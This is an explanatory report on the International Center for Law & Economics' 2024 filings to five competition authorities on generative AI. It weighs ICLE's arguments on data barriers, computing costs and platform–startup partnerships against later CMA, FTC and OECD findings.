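# The International Center for Law & Economics on Generative AI and Antitrust

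## What ICLE is and what it told the competition authorities

The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) is a nonprofit think tank in Portland, Oregon, whose research covers areas including antitrust, telecommunications and intellectual property. Between March and November 2024, it sent comments on generative AI and the foundation models underlying it to competition authorities in the European Union, the United Kingdom, Canada, the United States and Japan. Generative AI is software, such as ChatGPT, that produces text, images or code. Developers train foundation models on broad data and then adapt them to many products. Several authorities feared that Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft would extend their power in older digital markets to generative AI. ICLE told all five authorities essentially that new firms were entering and thriving, and that early intervention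 would probably do more harm than good.

### The organization and its money

The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) calls itself nonpartisan and works with more than fifty academic affiliates and research centers. Its *About L&E Programs* places the organization in the tradition of Ronald Coase, George Stigler, Frank Easterbrook and Henry Manne. Scholars in that tradition judge legal rules by their economic effects, and in antitrust they tend to ask whether consumers are worse off before asking how big a firm has become. ICLE also runs a blog, Truth on the Market, where outside authors write under their own names and do not speak for the organization.

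Geoffrey Manne, Henry Manne's son, founded ICLE and is its president. He and Dirk Auer, the director of competition policy, signed all five AI filings. Mario Zuniga also signed from the second filing on, and Kristian Stout and Lazar Radic from the fourth. Manne taught law at Lewis and Clark Law School and once worked in Microsoft's legal department, according to InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles advocacy groups and their donors. His Microsoft job is relevant because two of the three deals that ICLE defended before the British authority were Microsoft's, but it is only weak evidence of bias.

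ICLE does not disclose its donors, but InfluenceWatch found three of them in the donors' own tax filings: the Charles Koch Institute gave $592,000 in 2021, the Sarah Scaife Foundation $125,000 in 2022, and the Computer and Communications Industry Association $100,000 in 2022. The first two are better known for backing free-market causes than for any stake in AI. The third is a technology trade group that sides with the large platforms in court. It was one of four industry groups that asked the Washington Supreme Court to throw out a $35 million fine against Meta, according to MediaPost's *Tech Industry Backs Meta In Battle Over Political Ads*.

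Google is the donor that critics bring up most. *FTC Tech Hearings Stacked With Google-funded Speakers*, by the watchdog group Tech Transparency Project, describes ICLE as funded by Google and as the source of many papers defending the company against antitrust claims. The group's *From the Data* counts at least 50 antitrust studies by Google-funded academics between 2011 and 2013, including *Google and the Limits of Antitrust*, which Manne co-wrote. Dozens of scholars objected to their inclusion in the group's database, and some had done no more than work in a law clinic that received settlement money from a lawsuit against Google. Google's *Responding to the "Campaign for Accountability" report on academic research* defends the company's grants as ordinary support for research and names disclosure among the principles behind them. The watchdog's evidence predates the AI filings and does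 not establish that Google was funding ICLE in 2024.

At least one known donor represents firms that would gain if authorities left the large platforms alone, and the filings to the European Commission and the British authority contain no funding disclosure. Readers therefore have good reason to check ICLE's facts and its choice of evidence, especially where Manne and Auer support a claim with their own earlier survey of the literature, as they do on the economics of data. Neither fact makes the arguments wrong, and there is no evidence that any donor commissioned or shaped the AI filings. Manne was already disputing the idea of a "data barrier to entry" in 2015, years before ChatGPT.

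### Why the authorities moved early

Antitrust law, which most countries call competition law, bars rivals from fixing prices or dividing up customers, and bars a dominant firm from shutting out competitors by unfair means. Under merger control, authorities also review acquisitions and can try to stop those likely to weaken competition. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), for example, conducts an initial review of a deal and opens a longer "Phase II" inquiry if it still has concerns. Authorities often impose conditions on a deal instead of blocking it. In 2020 the European Commission let Google buy Fitbit, which makes fitness trackers, on the condition that Google keep Fitbit's data out of its advertising business. Merger control generally covers a deal only if one firm gains some control or influence over another, so it is hard to apply to investments that stop short of a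 purchase.

Most antitrust work starts with a particular deal or complaint. The authorities started work on generative AI before they had a case, largely because of what they thought had gone wrong with the previous generation of internet companies. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), thought enforcers had allowed markets to concentrate during Web 2.0, when search engines, social networks and online marketplaces grew up in the 2000s. Manne and Auer (2024), in *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics*, addressed to the European Commission, quote her as saying that "we don't want to repeat the mis-steps of the past with AI". They also quote an October 2023 submission to the US Copyright Office in which the FTC warned that large incumbents control both computing power and large stores of training data, and may have an incentive to use that control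 unlawfully to entrench themselves.

The CMA had opened a review of foundation models in May 2023. It published a first report that September and an update in April 2024, in which it counted more than 90 partnerships and investments linking the same few large technology firms to AI developers. On 24 April 2024 it invited comments on three arrangements: Amazon's partnership with the AI developer Anthropic, Microsoft's partnership with the French developer Mistral AI, and Microsoft's hiring of staff from the startup Inflection AI.

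In July 2024 the CMA, the European Commission, the FTC and the US Justice Department issued a joint statement on competition in foundation models and AI products. Manne, Auer and colleagues (2024), in *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics*, addressed to Japan's authority, summarize it as three risks: a few companies might control inputs that everyone needs, large digital firms might use their existing advantages to protect or extend their power, and major firms might use partnerships and investments to co-opt their challengers. The four agencies were warning the industry, but they announced no new rules or cases and acknowledged that the technology could bring large benefits.

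### Five filings and one core text

ICLE's filings responded to invitations like these. The first, dated 11 March 2024, went to the European Commission, which had asked in January for views on competition in generative AI. Manne and Auer wrote its 23 pages, and the other four filings build on that text. They describe the calls for intervention, trace many of them to a belief in data-network effects (more users yield more data, which improves the product and attracts more users), and argue that such effects matter little in generative AI. They finish with five "key takeaways" about data. They mention deals between platforms and startups only in passing.

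The second filing, *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics* (Manne, Auer and Zuniga, 2024), dated 9 May, concerns those deals. It responds to the CMA's April 2024 invitation to comment on partnerships, a follow-up to the foundation models review. The new material is mostly in the executive summary, which goes through the three arrangements and concludes that none appears to warrant a merger investigation. Manne, Auer and Zuniga also appeal to the national interest. Citing President Macron's complaint that the EU was regulating AI faster than its competitors, they suggest that Britain could draw AI investment away from the continent if the CMA treated such deals even-handedly, and that a mistaken intervention would therefore do Britain considerable harm.

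ICLE wrote the third filing, of 28 June, with the Macdonald-Laurier Institute, an Ottawa think tank whose domestic policy director, Aaron Wudrick, is a co-author. Canada's Competition Bureau had suggested in a discussion paper that mergers involving suppliers of AI chips or cloud services, and purchases of emerging rivals by large firms, could call for additional scrutiny. ICLE and the institute replied in *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics* (Manne, Auer and colleagues, 2024) that these worries were theoretical and that existing merger policy could handle them without special presumptions or a reversed burden of proof.

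ICLE also went well outside competition law. It urged the Canadian government to reconsider its plan to spend $2.4 billion mainly on computing power, and to favor AI applications, education and adoption by industry. It suggested the risk tiers of the EU's AI Act as a possible model for Canada, "if implemented reasonably". Seven weeks earlier, it had quoted Macron's criticism of the same law to the British as a warning. The two positions are compatible, since one can like the tiers and still fear the burden, but ICLE was plainly choosing its supporting material to suit the audience.

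The US Justice Department received the fourth filing on 15 July, after a workshop on AI competition that it had held with Stanford University at the end of May. In this 30-page filing, *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics*, Manne, Auer and colleagues (2024) expand the case more than in any other. They bring in open models, which outsiders can build on without paying for the initial training. They quote Susan Athey, until recently the department's chief antitrust economist, who thought that two or three open models of sufficient quality might be enough to constrain the commercial ones. They also argue at length for the first time that partnerships can strengthen competition. A long section covers market definition, the step in which an authority decides which products compete with each other, and there they urge officials to admit how little anyone yet knows.

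In October, the Japan Fair Trade Commission asked about access to chips, data and skilled staff. The fifth filing, dated 21 November, has a new section on chips. The commission put Nvidia's share of the market for graphics processors, the chips most AI models run on, at about 80%. Manne and colleagues answer that this figure is probably too high because other kinds of processor can do some of the same work. They point to competition from AMD and from the platforms' own chips, and add that other chipmakers could switch production if Nvidia raised its prices. They also say Nvidia would lose revenue if it refused to sell to AI developers.

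ICLE also sent the FTC comments in September 2023, written by Manne, Auer and four colleagues, on the draft merger guidelines from the FTC and the Justice Department. The later AI filings cite those comments for the point that a merger between direct rivals is more likely to hurt consumers than a merger between firms at different levels of a supply chain.

Much of the text in ICLE's five AI filings is the same. In each, ICLE opens its argument with Google's once "unassailable" data monopoly, describes enforcers as "champing at the bit", and gives the same five takeaways almost word for word. It also kept wording written for earlier filings. The Japanese filing still refers to a speech at "the conference that prompts these comments", which was the American workshop in May. In November, as in March, ICLE wrote that ChatGPT was by far the most successful chatbot "at the time of writing".

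Because the five filings reuse text, they amount to one analysis with additions rather than five separate reviews of the evidence, which affects how much weight they deserve. The market evidence at the core of that analysis comes largely from 2023 and the first weeks of 2024. Reusing text is normal in advocacy, and a think tank with a consistent view has no duty to rephrase it for each authority.

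### The thesis and what it concedes

ICLE argues that data cannot be the barrier to entry that competition authorities take it to be, because OpenAI, Midjourney and Anthropic grew alongside large platforms that held far more of it than anyone else. If those platforms are not about to dominate generative AI, ICLE reasons, they are challengers to the leading firm, which in 2024 was OpenAI, and their partnerships give other startups money and computing power to challenge it too. ICLE also warns that officials who act before they can tell where the markets begin and end may block the competition they hope to protect.

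The later steps depend on the first, which covers only part of what the authorities feared. In 2023 the FTC had named computing power alongside data. ICLE quoted that passage in its first filing but responded only to the point about data, and it did not include a section on chips until its fifth. The argument also works only if the platforms are strong enough to discipline OpenAI but not strong enough to replace it. That is possible, but it depends on how strong they are, which early figures on chatbot popularity cannot settle.

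Manne and colleagues told the CMA that they were not saying enforcers "shouldn't care about generative AI markets", only that they saw no apparent need at present for increased scrutiny. They accepted that data is valuable up to a point, and that Microsoft's license from Inflection could, depending on its terms, give Microsoft some limited control over Inflection's strategy. The broadest concession is in the first filing, where Manne and Auer allow that the platforms' existing services and capabilities, which seemed to hold them back in the early race, could become an advantage once AI firms have to make money and operate at scale.

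## Whether data and spending keep new AI firms out

ICLE's first argument is that the large platforms' stores of data do not protect them from new AI firms. It also makes this argument in *From Data Myths to Data Reality*, an article from early 2024 that shares most of its text with ICLE's filings. The argument is fairly strong, but ICLE says much less about the cost of computing power, which by 2026 looked like the bigger obstacle.

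### How data could protect a leader

Data-network effects arise when an online service improves by learning from its users' searches, clicks and corrections, and the improvements attract more users. If the firm learns enough this way, a newcomer is stuck, because it needs users to reach the quality that would attract them. The US Justice Department relied on this reasoning in its search case against Google. It alleged that search algorithms constantly learn from queries which results and ads work best, and that Google had denied rivals the scale they needed for this.

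Applying this argument to generative AI requires one more step, because the platforms gathered most of their data in other markets. ICLE quotes the economists Daniele Condorelli and Jorge Padilla, who describe two ways a firm can use data from one market to gain an advantage in another. It can use the data to run the new product better, and to predict what people will want, which makes the investment less risky for it than for other newcomers. The Furman Report, a 2019 review of digital competition for the British government, warned on similar grounds that large existing companies might be best placed to exploit AI.

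ICLE considers a 2023 model by the economists Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright perhaps the most comprehensive treatment of the subject. Hagiu and Wright distinguish learning across users from learning about one user. When people correct the suggestions of Grammarly, a writing assistant, the company can improve its suggestions for everyone, whereas an assistant that remembers one customer's projects and style gets better only for that customer. Learning across users gives the bigger firm a better product even for people who have never tried it. Learning about one user mainly makes existing customers reluctant to leave, because a rival would start with no knowledge of them. ICLE describes both but responds almost entirely to learning across users, and does not explain why a chatbot that remembers its users would fail to keep them.

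### ICLE's reply

ICLE first objects to calling data a barrier to entry at all. It argues that firms use data to make products better or cheaper, so by that logic every improvement or price cut by a leading firm would also be a barrier. Competition itself would then be the problem, and firms would have to hold back to leave room for others. This is a sound warning against punishing success, but a barrier to entry is a feature of a market, and an authority can observe that rivals cannot match a product without blaming the firm that made it. The OECD's *Artificial intelligence, data and competition* (2024), a background paper from an organization of mostly wealthy countries, notes that some factors can seriously weaken competition even when nobody has broken the law. Such factors are often central to merger control, because the authority has to predict what will happen to the market.

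ICLE then argues that returns to data diminish, so having enough data matters much more than having the most. It relies on a 2019 literature review by the economist Catherine Tucker, who found little evidence of economies of scale in digital data where one would expect them, and on Manne and Auer's own 2021 survey. It also fairly criticizes the Furman Report's section on data advantages for citing only two empirical studies, which contradict each other. But Tucker's review and Manne and Auer's survey both came out before ChatGPT, so they are weak evidence about training foundation models.

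An invented example shows how much a lead in data can matter when returns diminish. Suppose a chatbot's error rate falls by 10% each time its developer doubles the data. The leader has 400 million recorded conversations and gets 10% of questions wrong. A rival with 100 million is two doublings behind, so its error rate is 10% ÷ (0.9 × 0.9), or about 12.3%. It makes about 23% more errors than the leader.

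Returns diminish here, since another 100 million conversations would lower the rival's error rate by 1.2 percentage points and the leader's by only 0.3. Hagiu and Wright similarly observe that the newcomer in their model has more left to learn. The gap between the two error rates shrinks as both firms collect more data, but the rival still makes 23% more errors as long as the leader has four times as much. A firm has "enough" data only if more would make almost no difference to customers, and ICLE asserts that such a point exists without showing where it is. A law firm would probably notice the extra errors, though someone who wants a birthday poem may not.

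A rival may not need the leader's data, because useful data is often public. ICLE says that OpenAI relies largely on public datasets and gives GSM8K as its example. That is a poor example, since GSM8K contains only about 8,500 school mathematics problems, far too few to train a general model. The broader claim has better support from the OECD, which found in 2024 that much of the training data seemed to come from the internet and that proprietary data had not yet played a major part. The OECD was unsure this would last, because public text might run short and copyright rulings could make licensed collections more valuable. ICLE also cites research in which models trained on synthetic (software-generated) images outperformed models trained on real ones. The OECD was more doubtful about synthetic data and thought that foundation models would still need a reasonable amount of human data.

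Developers can also buy data. In the 2025 version of *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?*, Alden Abbott and Satya Marar, who are not ICLE staff, argue that thriving data markets already give developers the access they need. Those markets help a newcomer only if it can pay. In the published version, Abbott and Marar (2026) describe the fear they reject as extending to firms with "the resources to acquire that data".

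The most useful data may also be specific to a task. A travel startup would learn more from a booking site's records than from Google's general profiles, and Uber and Lyft had no customer data when they took on the cab companies. This is a good reply to the idea that platforms can carry their advantage from one market into any other. But data still matters, because somebody holds the relevant records for each task. Manne and colleagues come close to saying so in their Japanese filing, where they argue that Japanese-language data gives local firms an advantage over global ones in some niches. If so, the right data can also protect a platform that holds it.

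Finally, ICLE argues that engineering matters more than the volume of data. A model trained on a few well-chosen photographs may draw a better basketball than one trained on a large, unselected set. Google overtook Yahoo in search with far fewer users and a better ranking algorithm, and TikTok grew despite competition from Instagram. In the invented example, a training method that cut the rival's errors by 19% would bring it level with the leader. ICLE's historical examples show that a large head start in users is not always decisive, but they include only winners, so they don't show how many good products failed against a leader with more data. Marty and Warin (2025) take the opposite view in *Territorial Control of Data and Compute in Generative AI*, arguing that high-quality data and computing infrastructure have become the decisive assets, ahead of talent or new model designs alone.

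### The early lead of ChatGPT

ICLE's main evidence was ChatGPT's success. In its article, ICLE put ChatGPT's estimated market share at 60% but acknowledged that reliable numbers were hard to find. Google Trends data from January 2024 showed nine times as much interest in ChatGPT as in Bard, Google's own chatbot. In April 2023, ChatGPT had 206.7 million unique visitors and Bard had 19.5 million. In its Japanese filing, ICLE described the 60% more carefully, as a share of visits to online AI tools. An August 2024 Truth on the Market post summarizing ICLE's American filing put the share at almost 69.9%. Manne and colleagues told the CMA that Meta's Llama and Google's Bard, by then renamed Gemini, had "struggled to gain traction".

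These figures show that the data Google and Meta already held did not give them an early lead. They do not test whether there is a feedback loop, because such a loop would also produce a large share for OpenAI, which now had the most users. ICLE also did not mention a sign of change in the Similarweb article it cites for the April visitor numbers, which is titled *As ChatGPT Growth Flattened in May, Google Bard Rose 187%*. The OECD was more cautious in May 2024. It thought that user feedback had been relatively unimportant so far, but that this might not remain true.

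### The cost of computing

Large firms may have to behave well if others can easily enter their market. William Baumol, John Panzar and Robert Willig developed this idea in 1982 as the theory of contestable markets. In a perfectly contestable market, even a monopolist has to keep its prices close to its costs, because an outsider could otherwise enter, undercut it and leave without a loss. The theory depends on low sunk costs, which are costs a firm cannot recover when it leaves. An airline that fails on one route can fly its aircraft on another. An AI developer can rent computing power from a cloud provider, or buy chips and resell them if its model fails. But it cannot recover what it spent on salaries, electricity and rented chip time to train the model.

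Those costs were already high when ICLE wrote. The OECD reported estimates of $78 million for the computing power that trained OpenAI's GPT-4 and $191 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. When ICLE finally discussed chips, in the Japanese filing, it dealt mainly with whether Nvidia would refuse to supply AI developers and did not consider whether a newcomer could afford the chips. Manne and colleagues also quote the Japanese authority's remark that a few major companies dominate cloud services, but do not respond to it.

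The International Center for Law & Economics gives reasons of varying strength for expecting more competition in chips. It counts ordinary central processors among the alternatives to Nvidia's products, although the OECD considers them less suitable for training foundation models. Google's own chips are a more serious alternative, but Google is itself one of the large platforms. The center bases its hope that other chipmakers would switch production on Nvidia's own move from video games into AI. The OECD's *Competition in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025) gives reasons to doubt that they could switch quickly: chip plants take years to build, manufacturing tools can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and a rival to Nvidia also needs well-developed software.

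According to the same paper, three segments are each led by a company with more than 80% of sales: advanced chip-printing machines, the manufacture of advanced AI chips, and graphics processors for AI. Amazon, Google and Microsoft together have more than 60% of cloud services. The OECD says high profits in these markets can be seen, at least at first, as a reward for innovation, and it does not treat this concentration as proof of harm. It is concerned about what a company does once it dominates a market. Its 2024 paper had warned that a firm with market power in computing that also sold AI models might have both the means and the motive to keep computing power from its rivals.

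Abbott, a former FTC general counsel who wrote as an outside author on ICLE's blog, addresses cost more directly than ICLE does. In *AI, Antitrust, and the Mirage of Data Dominance*, Abbott (2026) accepts that training leading models is expensive, but replies that many industries require large upfront investments and that "antitrust law distinguishes between high cost and unlawful entry barrier". He also argues that training the best models is only one part of the market, and that a company can win in legal research or accounting without doing it.

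Economists have long disagreed about whether high costs count as a barrier to entry. George Stigler counted only costs that newcomers bear and established firms do not. Joe Bain also counted economies of scale, if they let established firms keep prices high without attracting entry. By Stigler's definition, Abbott is right that a training cost every firm must pay is not a barrier. But a platform that trains in its own data centers and pays out of its existing profits does not face the same cost as a startup. Abbott also calls generative AI "highly contestable". By Baumol, Panzar and Willig's test, that depends on sunk costs, not on whether anyone has acted unlawfully.

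Abbott supports his case with two figures from Stanford University's 2025 AI Index. The first is that the cost of running a system about as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. That greatly helps firms that build products on existing models, but it doesn't measure the cost of training a new leading model. The second figure is stronger evidence. On some benchmarks, the gap between the best closed models and the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, shrank from 8.04% in January 2024 to 1.70% in February 2025. But someone still has to pay to train an open-weight model in the first place and remain willing to give it away.

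### The market in 2026

The number of competitors has grown much as ICLE would have hoped. The OECD's 2026 brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* counts 47 language model developers in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024. Quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80% over the same period. The number of developers offering the best performance available at some price rose from two to eight in three years, and models usually held that position for only a few months. The OECD still calls the market highly oligopolistic. Rapid turnover is evidence of strong rivalry, but it also gives a newcomer little time to earn back the cost of training before its model is out of date.

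The makeup of this leading group supports ICLE's argument about data. According to the OECD, the group includes both large platforms and specialized AI companies from the United States and China. Newcomers have therefore joined the leaders without the data that the platforms gathered in other markets, although startups such as Anthropic and OpenAI have depended on large backers for money and computing power.

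Turnover among the leaders supports ICLE's argument better than ChatGPT's early popularity did. If user data secured a lead, the early leaders should have pulled further ahead in quality and price, but they did not. However, the OECD measured models and found data on market shares hard to obtain. A company can fall behind in quality and still keep customers who are used to its product.

The presence of large platforms in the same group is harder to interpret. It fits ICLE's suggestion that they might become important challengers to OpenAI. But the authorities were also worried about strong platforms, and the OECD's figures cannot show whether these platforms reached the group through engineering, data, their own chips or money.

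Evidence on open models also supports ICLE's position. The OECD finds that open-source development has lowered the cost of entry, put pressure on established firms' prices and reduced dependence on a few suppliers. But it adds that open models can draw developers into one company's ecosystem, which strengthens whichever company moved first. Open models can hold down prices for work that does not need the best system, but they put less pressure on prices for the best systems.

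The evidence on spending is the least favorable to ICLE's position. The OECD reports that the five largest US technology firms made $400 billion in capital investments in 2025 and were forecast to make $660 billion in 2026. It lists sunk costs, which make a market less contestable, among the features of both cloud infrastructure and foundation models. It also thinks that the few firms that own AI infrastructure may cope better than smaller rivals with rising energy costs and tighter financing.

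This investment could still help newcomers if the firms building data centers end up competing to rent out their computing power. But a startup without its own data centers will have to rent, and the biggest cloud providers also sell their own AI models.

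## Partnerships and hiring deals between large platforms and AI startups

Startups that cannot build their own data centers often enter AI partnerships, in which a large platform gives them money, computing power or access to customers without buying them. In a license-and-hire deal, a platform hires a startup's key staff and licenses its technology, but the startup remains a legal entity. ICLE told the authorities that the best-known deals of both kinds were probably harmless and might well strengthen competition. The British authority let all five deals it examined go ahead, but often for reasons other than ICLE's.

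### ICLE's test for harm

In its filing to the CMA, ICLE considered whether platforms' investments gave them a controlling stake, board seats or special voting rights, or exclusive terms that would keep others from using a startup's models. Amazon had reportedly invested $4 billion in Anthropic, then valued at $18.4 billion, which suggests a stake of about 22%. ICLE acknowledged that the exact shareholding was not public, but cited reports that Amazon would get no board seat or special voting rights. Microsoft was investing $16 million in Mistral, valued at $2.1 billion, for a stake of less than 1%.

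In the Inflection deal, Microsoft hired two of the company's three founders and paid $620 million for nonexclusive rights to sell access to Inflection's model through its Azure cloud service. ICLE said that merger law did not currently cover the hiring. It had seen no reports of exclusivity in any of the three deals and concluded that they were "extremely unlikely" to harm competition.

The test works well for Mistral but is too narrow for Amazon, because ICLE mostly asked whether Amazon controlled Anthropic, and British merger law sets a lower bar. The CMA can review a deal if one firm gains "material influence" over another. *Competition law at a technological inflection point*, by the law firm Macfarlanes, explains this as the ability to influence the target's policy and strategic direction. De facto control and legal control are higher levels. A minority shareholder can have material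 influence, and the law firm Weil notes that the AI cases gave the CMA a chance to consider whether supply contracts can create it too.

### The case that partnerships help

ICLE made its case for these deals to the US Justice Department. Manne and colleagues reason that startups would raise money elsewhere if the platforms offered nothing special, so the platforms must be either paying extra to protect a monopoly or contributing something other investors cannot. They think the second is more likely. Platforms can invest quickly because the sums are small relative to their size, and a startup can use their data centers to reach customers sooner and more cheaply.

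They also say that startups benefit from equity finance (money raised by selling shares) and that firms in highly competitive markets tend to prefer it to debt. Their evidence for this preference is weak because the study they quote found such firms moving away from bank loans, which could mean that the firms issued bonds instead of shares.

Another argument concerns holdup, which can happen when one firm makes an investment that is useful only with a particular partner, and the partner then demands better terms. Suppose Anthropic spends a year adapting its models to Amazon's chips. Amazon could then raise its prices, knowing that Anthropic would waste that work by leaving. If Anthropic expects this, it may never adapt its models, even though both companies would gain if it did.

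Owning part of Anthropic gives Amazon less reason to charge it more. With a 22% stake, Amazon loses roughly 22 cents in the value of its Anthropic shares for each extra dollar it charges. It still gains about 78 cents, so the protection is only partial. Manne and colleagues cite the economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart, who argued that ownership can solve such problems because the owner decides whatever the contract leaves open. That solution requires control, but ICLE calls the partnerships harmless mainly because they don't transfer control.

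Finally, Manne and colleagues argue that large platforms' funding of AI startups creates stronger rivals to OpenAI, which might welcome an authority cutting off a competitor's funding. This argument fits Amazon's support for Anthropic but fits Microsoft's deals less well, because Microsoft was already OpenAI's main backer.

### The partnership ICLE left out

In its British filing, ICLE said little about Microsoft and OpenAI, mentioning only that the European Commission was investigating Microsoft's investment. It had a good reason, since the CMA was asking about three other deals and had already consulted separately on the Microsoft and OpenAI partnership. That consultation closed in January 2024, according to the CMA's *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* page.

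ICLE's section on partnerships again examined only Amazon–Anthropic, Microsoft–Mistral and Microsoft–Inflection, although the Justice Department's invitation was not limited to those deals. Elsewhere in the filing, a footnote quotes two commentators who said that Microsoft owned 49% of OpenAI and had "extraordinary influence" over it. ICLE cited them as an example of the fears it was disputing, but did not examine their claim in the partnerships section.

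Under ICLE's test, Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI would have raised questions. OpenAI publicly named Microsoft its exclusive cloud provider in 2019. Microsoft held an observer seat on OpenAI's board until July 2024, and one person sat on both companies' boards for more than three years, according to the FTC staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). Microsoft was also entitled to a share of OpenAI's profits, reportedly capped at $92 billion. It may still have wanted Mistral's models and Inflection's staff to depend less on OpenAI, but it stood to lose money if a rival seriously harmed OpenAI.

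The terms changed in October 2025, when the two companies announced that Microsoft would hold about 27% of OpenAI's restructured business and give up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's new computing contracts. OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of Azure services. The new terms gave OpenAI more freedom to use other suppliers, but also made it a very large Microsoft customer for years.

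### The CMA's five decisions

The CMA decided all five cases between May 2024 and March 2025.

| Deal | Decision | Outcome and main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–Mistral | May 2024 | Outside merger control: Microsoft had no material influence |
| Microsoft–Inflection | September 2024 | Within merger control, but cleared: Inflection was too weak a competitor |
| Amazon–Anthropic | September 2024 | Outside merger control: Anthropic's British business was too small |
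| Google–Anthropic | November 2024 | Outside merger control: Google had no material influence |
| Microsoft–OpenAI | March 2025 | Outside merger control: Microsoft's influence had not grown into de facto control |

The Mistral decision most directly supports ICLE's view that such investments need not bring influence. The CMA looked beyond Microsoft's small shareholding and found that the companies' other agreements did not make Mistral dependent on Microsoft, as the law firm Linklaters explains in *The rise of 'intelligent' partnerships*. The Google decision is also consistent with ICLE's view. The Amazon decision offers weaker support because the CMA did not have to decide whether Amazon had influence over Anthropic.

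ICLE was right about the outcome of the Inflection case but wrong about the law, at least in Britain. According to the CMA's *Summary of phase 1 decision*, Microsoft hired almost the whole team, far more than the two founders ICLE mentioned. The CMA reasoned that development staff are central to any company building foundation models or chatbots, because the technology soon becomes obsolete without them. It found that the team's know-how and a license to Inflection's technology gave Microsoft enough of the business for merger control to apply.

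The CMA then cleared the deal because Inflection was putting little competitive pressure on Microsoft. Under that reasoning, the CMA could still challenge a similar deal with a stronger startup.

Macfarlanes's *Open and shut* explains that because the CMA concluded Microsoft had had material influence over OpenAI since 2019, the partnership could qualify for review only if Microsoft had since gained a higher level of control. In *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), the CMA found that it had not. Joel Bamford, a CMA executive director, warned that the decision concerned jurisdiction and did not clear the partnership of competition concerns, according to ITPro's *The CMA just dropped its probe into the Microsoft–OpenAI deal*.

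The CMA took almost 15 months to reach that decision, and formally opened its inquiry only the day before announcing the result. TechRadar reported in *UK regulator clears Microsoft’s $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay* that some critics suspected the British government's push for economic growth had influenced the result, but the timing alone does not show that. The CMA did not decide whether Microsoft's influence over OpenAI harms competition. Microsoft–Inflection was the only one of the five deals that the CMA cleared after assessing its effect on competition.

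### What the FTC's staff found in the contracts

The FTC can order companies to hand over documents even when it does not suspect them of breaking the law. In January 2024 it used that power to study Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. By the time the staff published their report a year later, the publicly reported investments were $13.75 billion by Microsoft, $8 billion by Amazon and $2.55 billion by Google. Much of the report's evidence is anonymous, so readers often cannot tell which partnership a finding concerns. The staff did not decide whether any of the deals harmed competition or broke the law.

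The FTC staff found that the partnerships gave cloud companies less control than ownership would, but more than an ordinary investment would. Amazon and Google both reportedly held nonvoting shares in Anthropic, which supports ICLE's point about control. But at least one partnership let the cloud company's executives consult with or advise the startup, and at least one gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions. The staff said the partners had used such rights to varying degrees.

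The contracts also required at least one startup to keep the models on its partner's cloud as good and as current as those it sold directly. The partnerships generally required startups to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's cloud services. Anthropic committed to spend at least $4 billion with Amazon, reportedly over five years, and at least $3 billion with Google.

The Wall Street Journal reported these spending commitments in November 2023, six months before ICLE told the CMA that none of the three deals included "competitively significant behavioral commitments". ICLE seems to have been thinking of terms that stop other companies from using a startup's models, which a spending commitment does not do. But a spending commitment makes it harder for the startup to change suppliers and for a rival cloud company to win its business.

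ICLE's test also leaves out the information that partners share. At least one cloud company could see revenue and customer numbers for the startup's own service, and at least one planned to train its models on its partner's output. One described its partnership as a bridge until its own model was competitive. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all develop models that may compete with their partners' models, so these are partly deals between rivals. ICLE had told the Justice Department that a platform's purchase of an AI startup poses little risk because it is not a merger between direct competitors.

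ICLE could not have seen the confidential contracts and openly relied on public reports. But the FTC's staff found that those reports left gaps, including in the details of what the partners exchanged. The absence of reports was therefore weak evidence for a conclusion as strong as "extremely unlikely".

Some of the evidence supports ICLE's positive case. Startups got engineering help, access to business customers, and discounts on computing that were sometimes much larger than certain advertised discounts. At least one company in the study thought partnerships were an important way for developers to get enough computing power to stay ahead. But the shortage of computing power can also hurt startups without a partner. In 2023, one of the cloud companies wrote that it could not serve a growing number of startups that needed short bursts of computing power but were unable to sign long contracts.

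### The dispute over hiring deals

After Inflection, Amazon made a license-and-hire deal with Adept and Google made one with Character.AI, both in 2024. Meta later hired the founder of Scale AI and paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of the company, according to NAAG, the association of US state attorneys general. Names for these arrangements include "reverse acquihires", "quasi-mergers" and, in Hutchinson (2026), "pracquisitions". An ordinary acquihire is a deal made mainly to hire a firm's staff, often by buying the whole firm.

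In the United States, the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act requires firms to notify the authorities before large acquisitions. The American Action Forum explains in *FTC Eyes Reverse Acquihires in AI Sector* that a company generally does not notify them when it hires a startup's staff and licenses its technology without buying shares or a controlling interest. The company can have the staff at work within weeks. The authorities can still investigate, but often only after the team has moved.

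By early 2026, American officials were paying closer attention to these deals. FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson said his agency would examine them and might issue new guidance. Omar Assefi, the acting head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, called them a "red flag" when they seemed designed to avoid merger review. Senators Elizabeth Warren, Ron Wyden and Richard Blumenthal called the deals "de facto" mergers and pressed for investigations.

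Two posts on ICLE's blog, Truth on the Market, defended the deals that spring. *Acquihires and Other Antitrust Ghost Stories*, from March, compares concern about the deals to earlier fears about "killer acquisitions", in which a large firm buys a young rival to shut it down. Researchers had found evidence of these in the drug industry, but much less in digital markets. The post accepts that an acquihire can harm competition, but disputes that such deals are inherently harmful or designed to evade review. It argues that existing merger rules are adequate.

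*Acquihires and Antitrust*, from April, goes further, arguing that US law rightly leaves most of these deals alone. Section 7 of the Clayton Act bars acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition, but the post argues that the structural effects of moving staff are too fleeting to meet that standard. It also finds the harm too speculative to violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which bars agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. It adds that these deals give founders a way out of their companies and let workers change jobs. On a panel described in Cornerstone Research's *Acquihires and Labor Markets*, a lawyer said the FTC would be in an awkward position if it attacked mass hiring while promoting workers' freedom to move between jobs.

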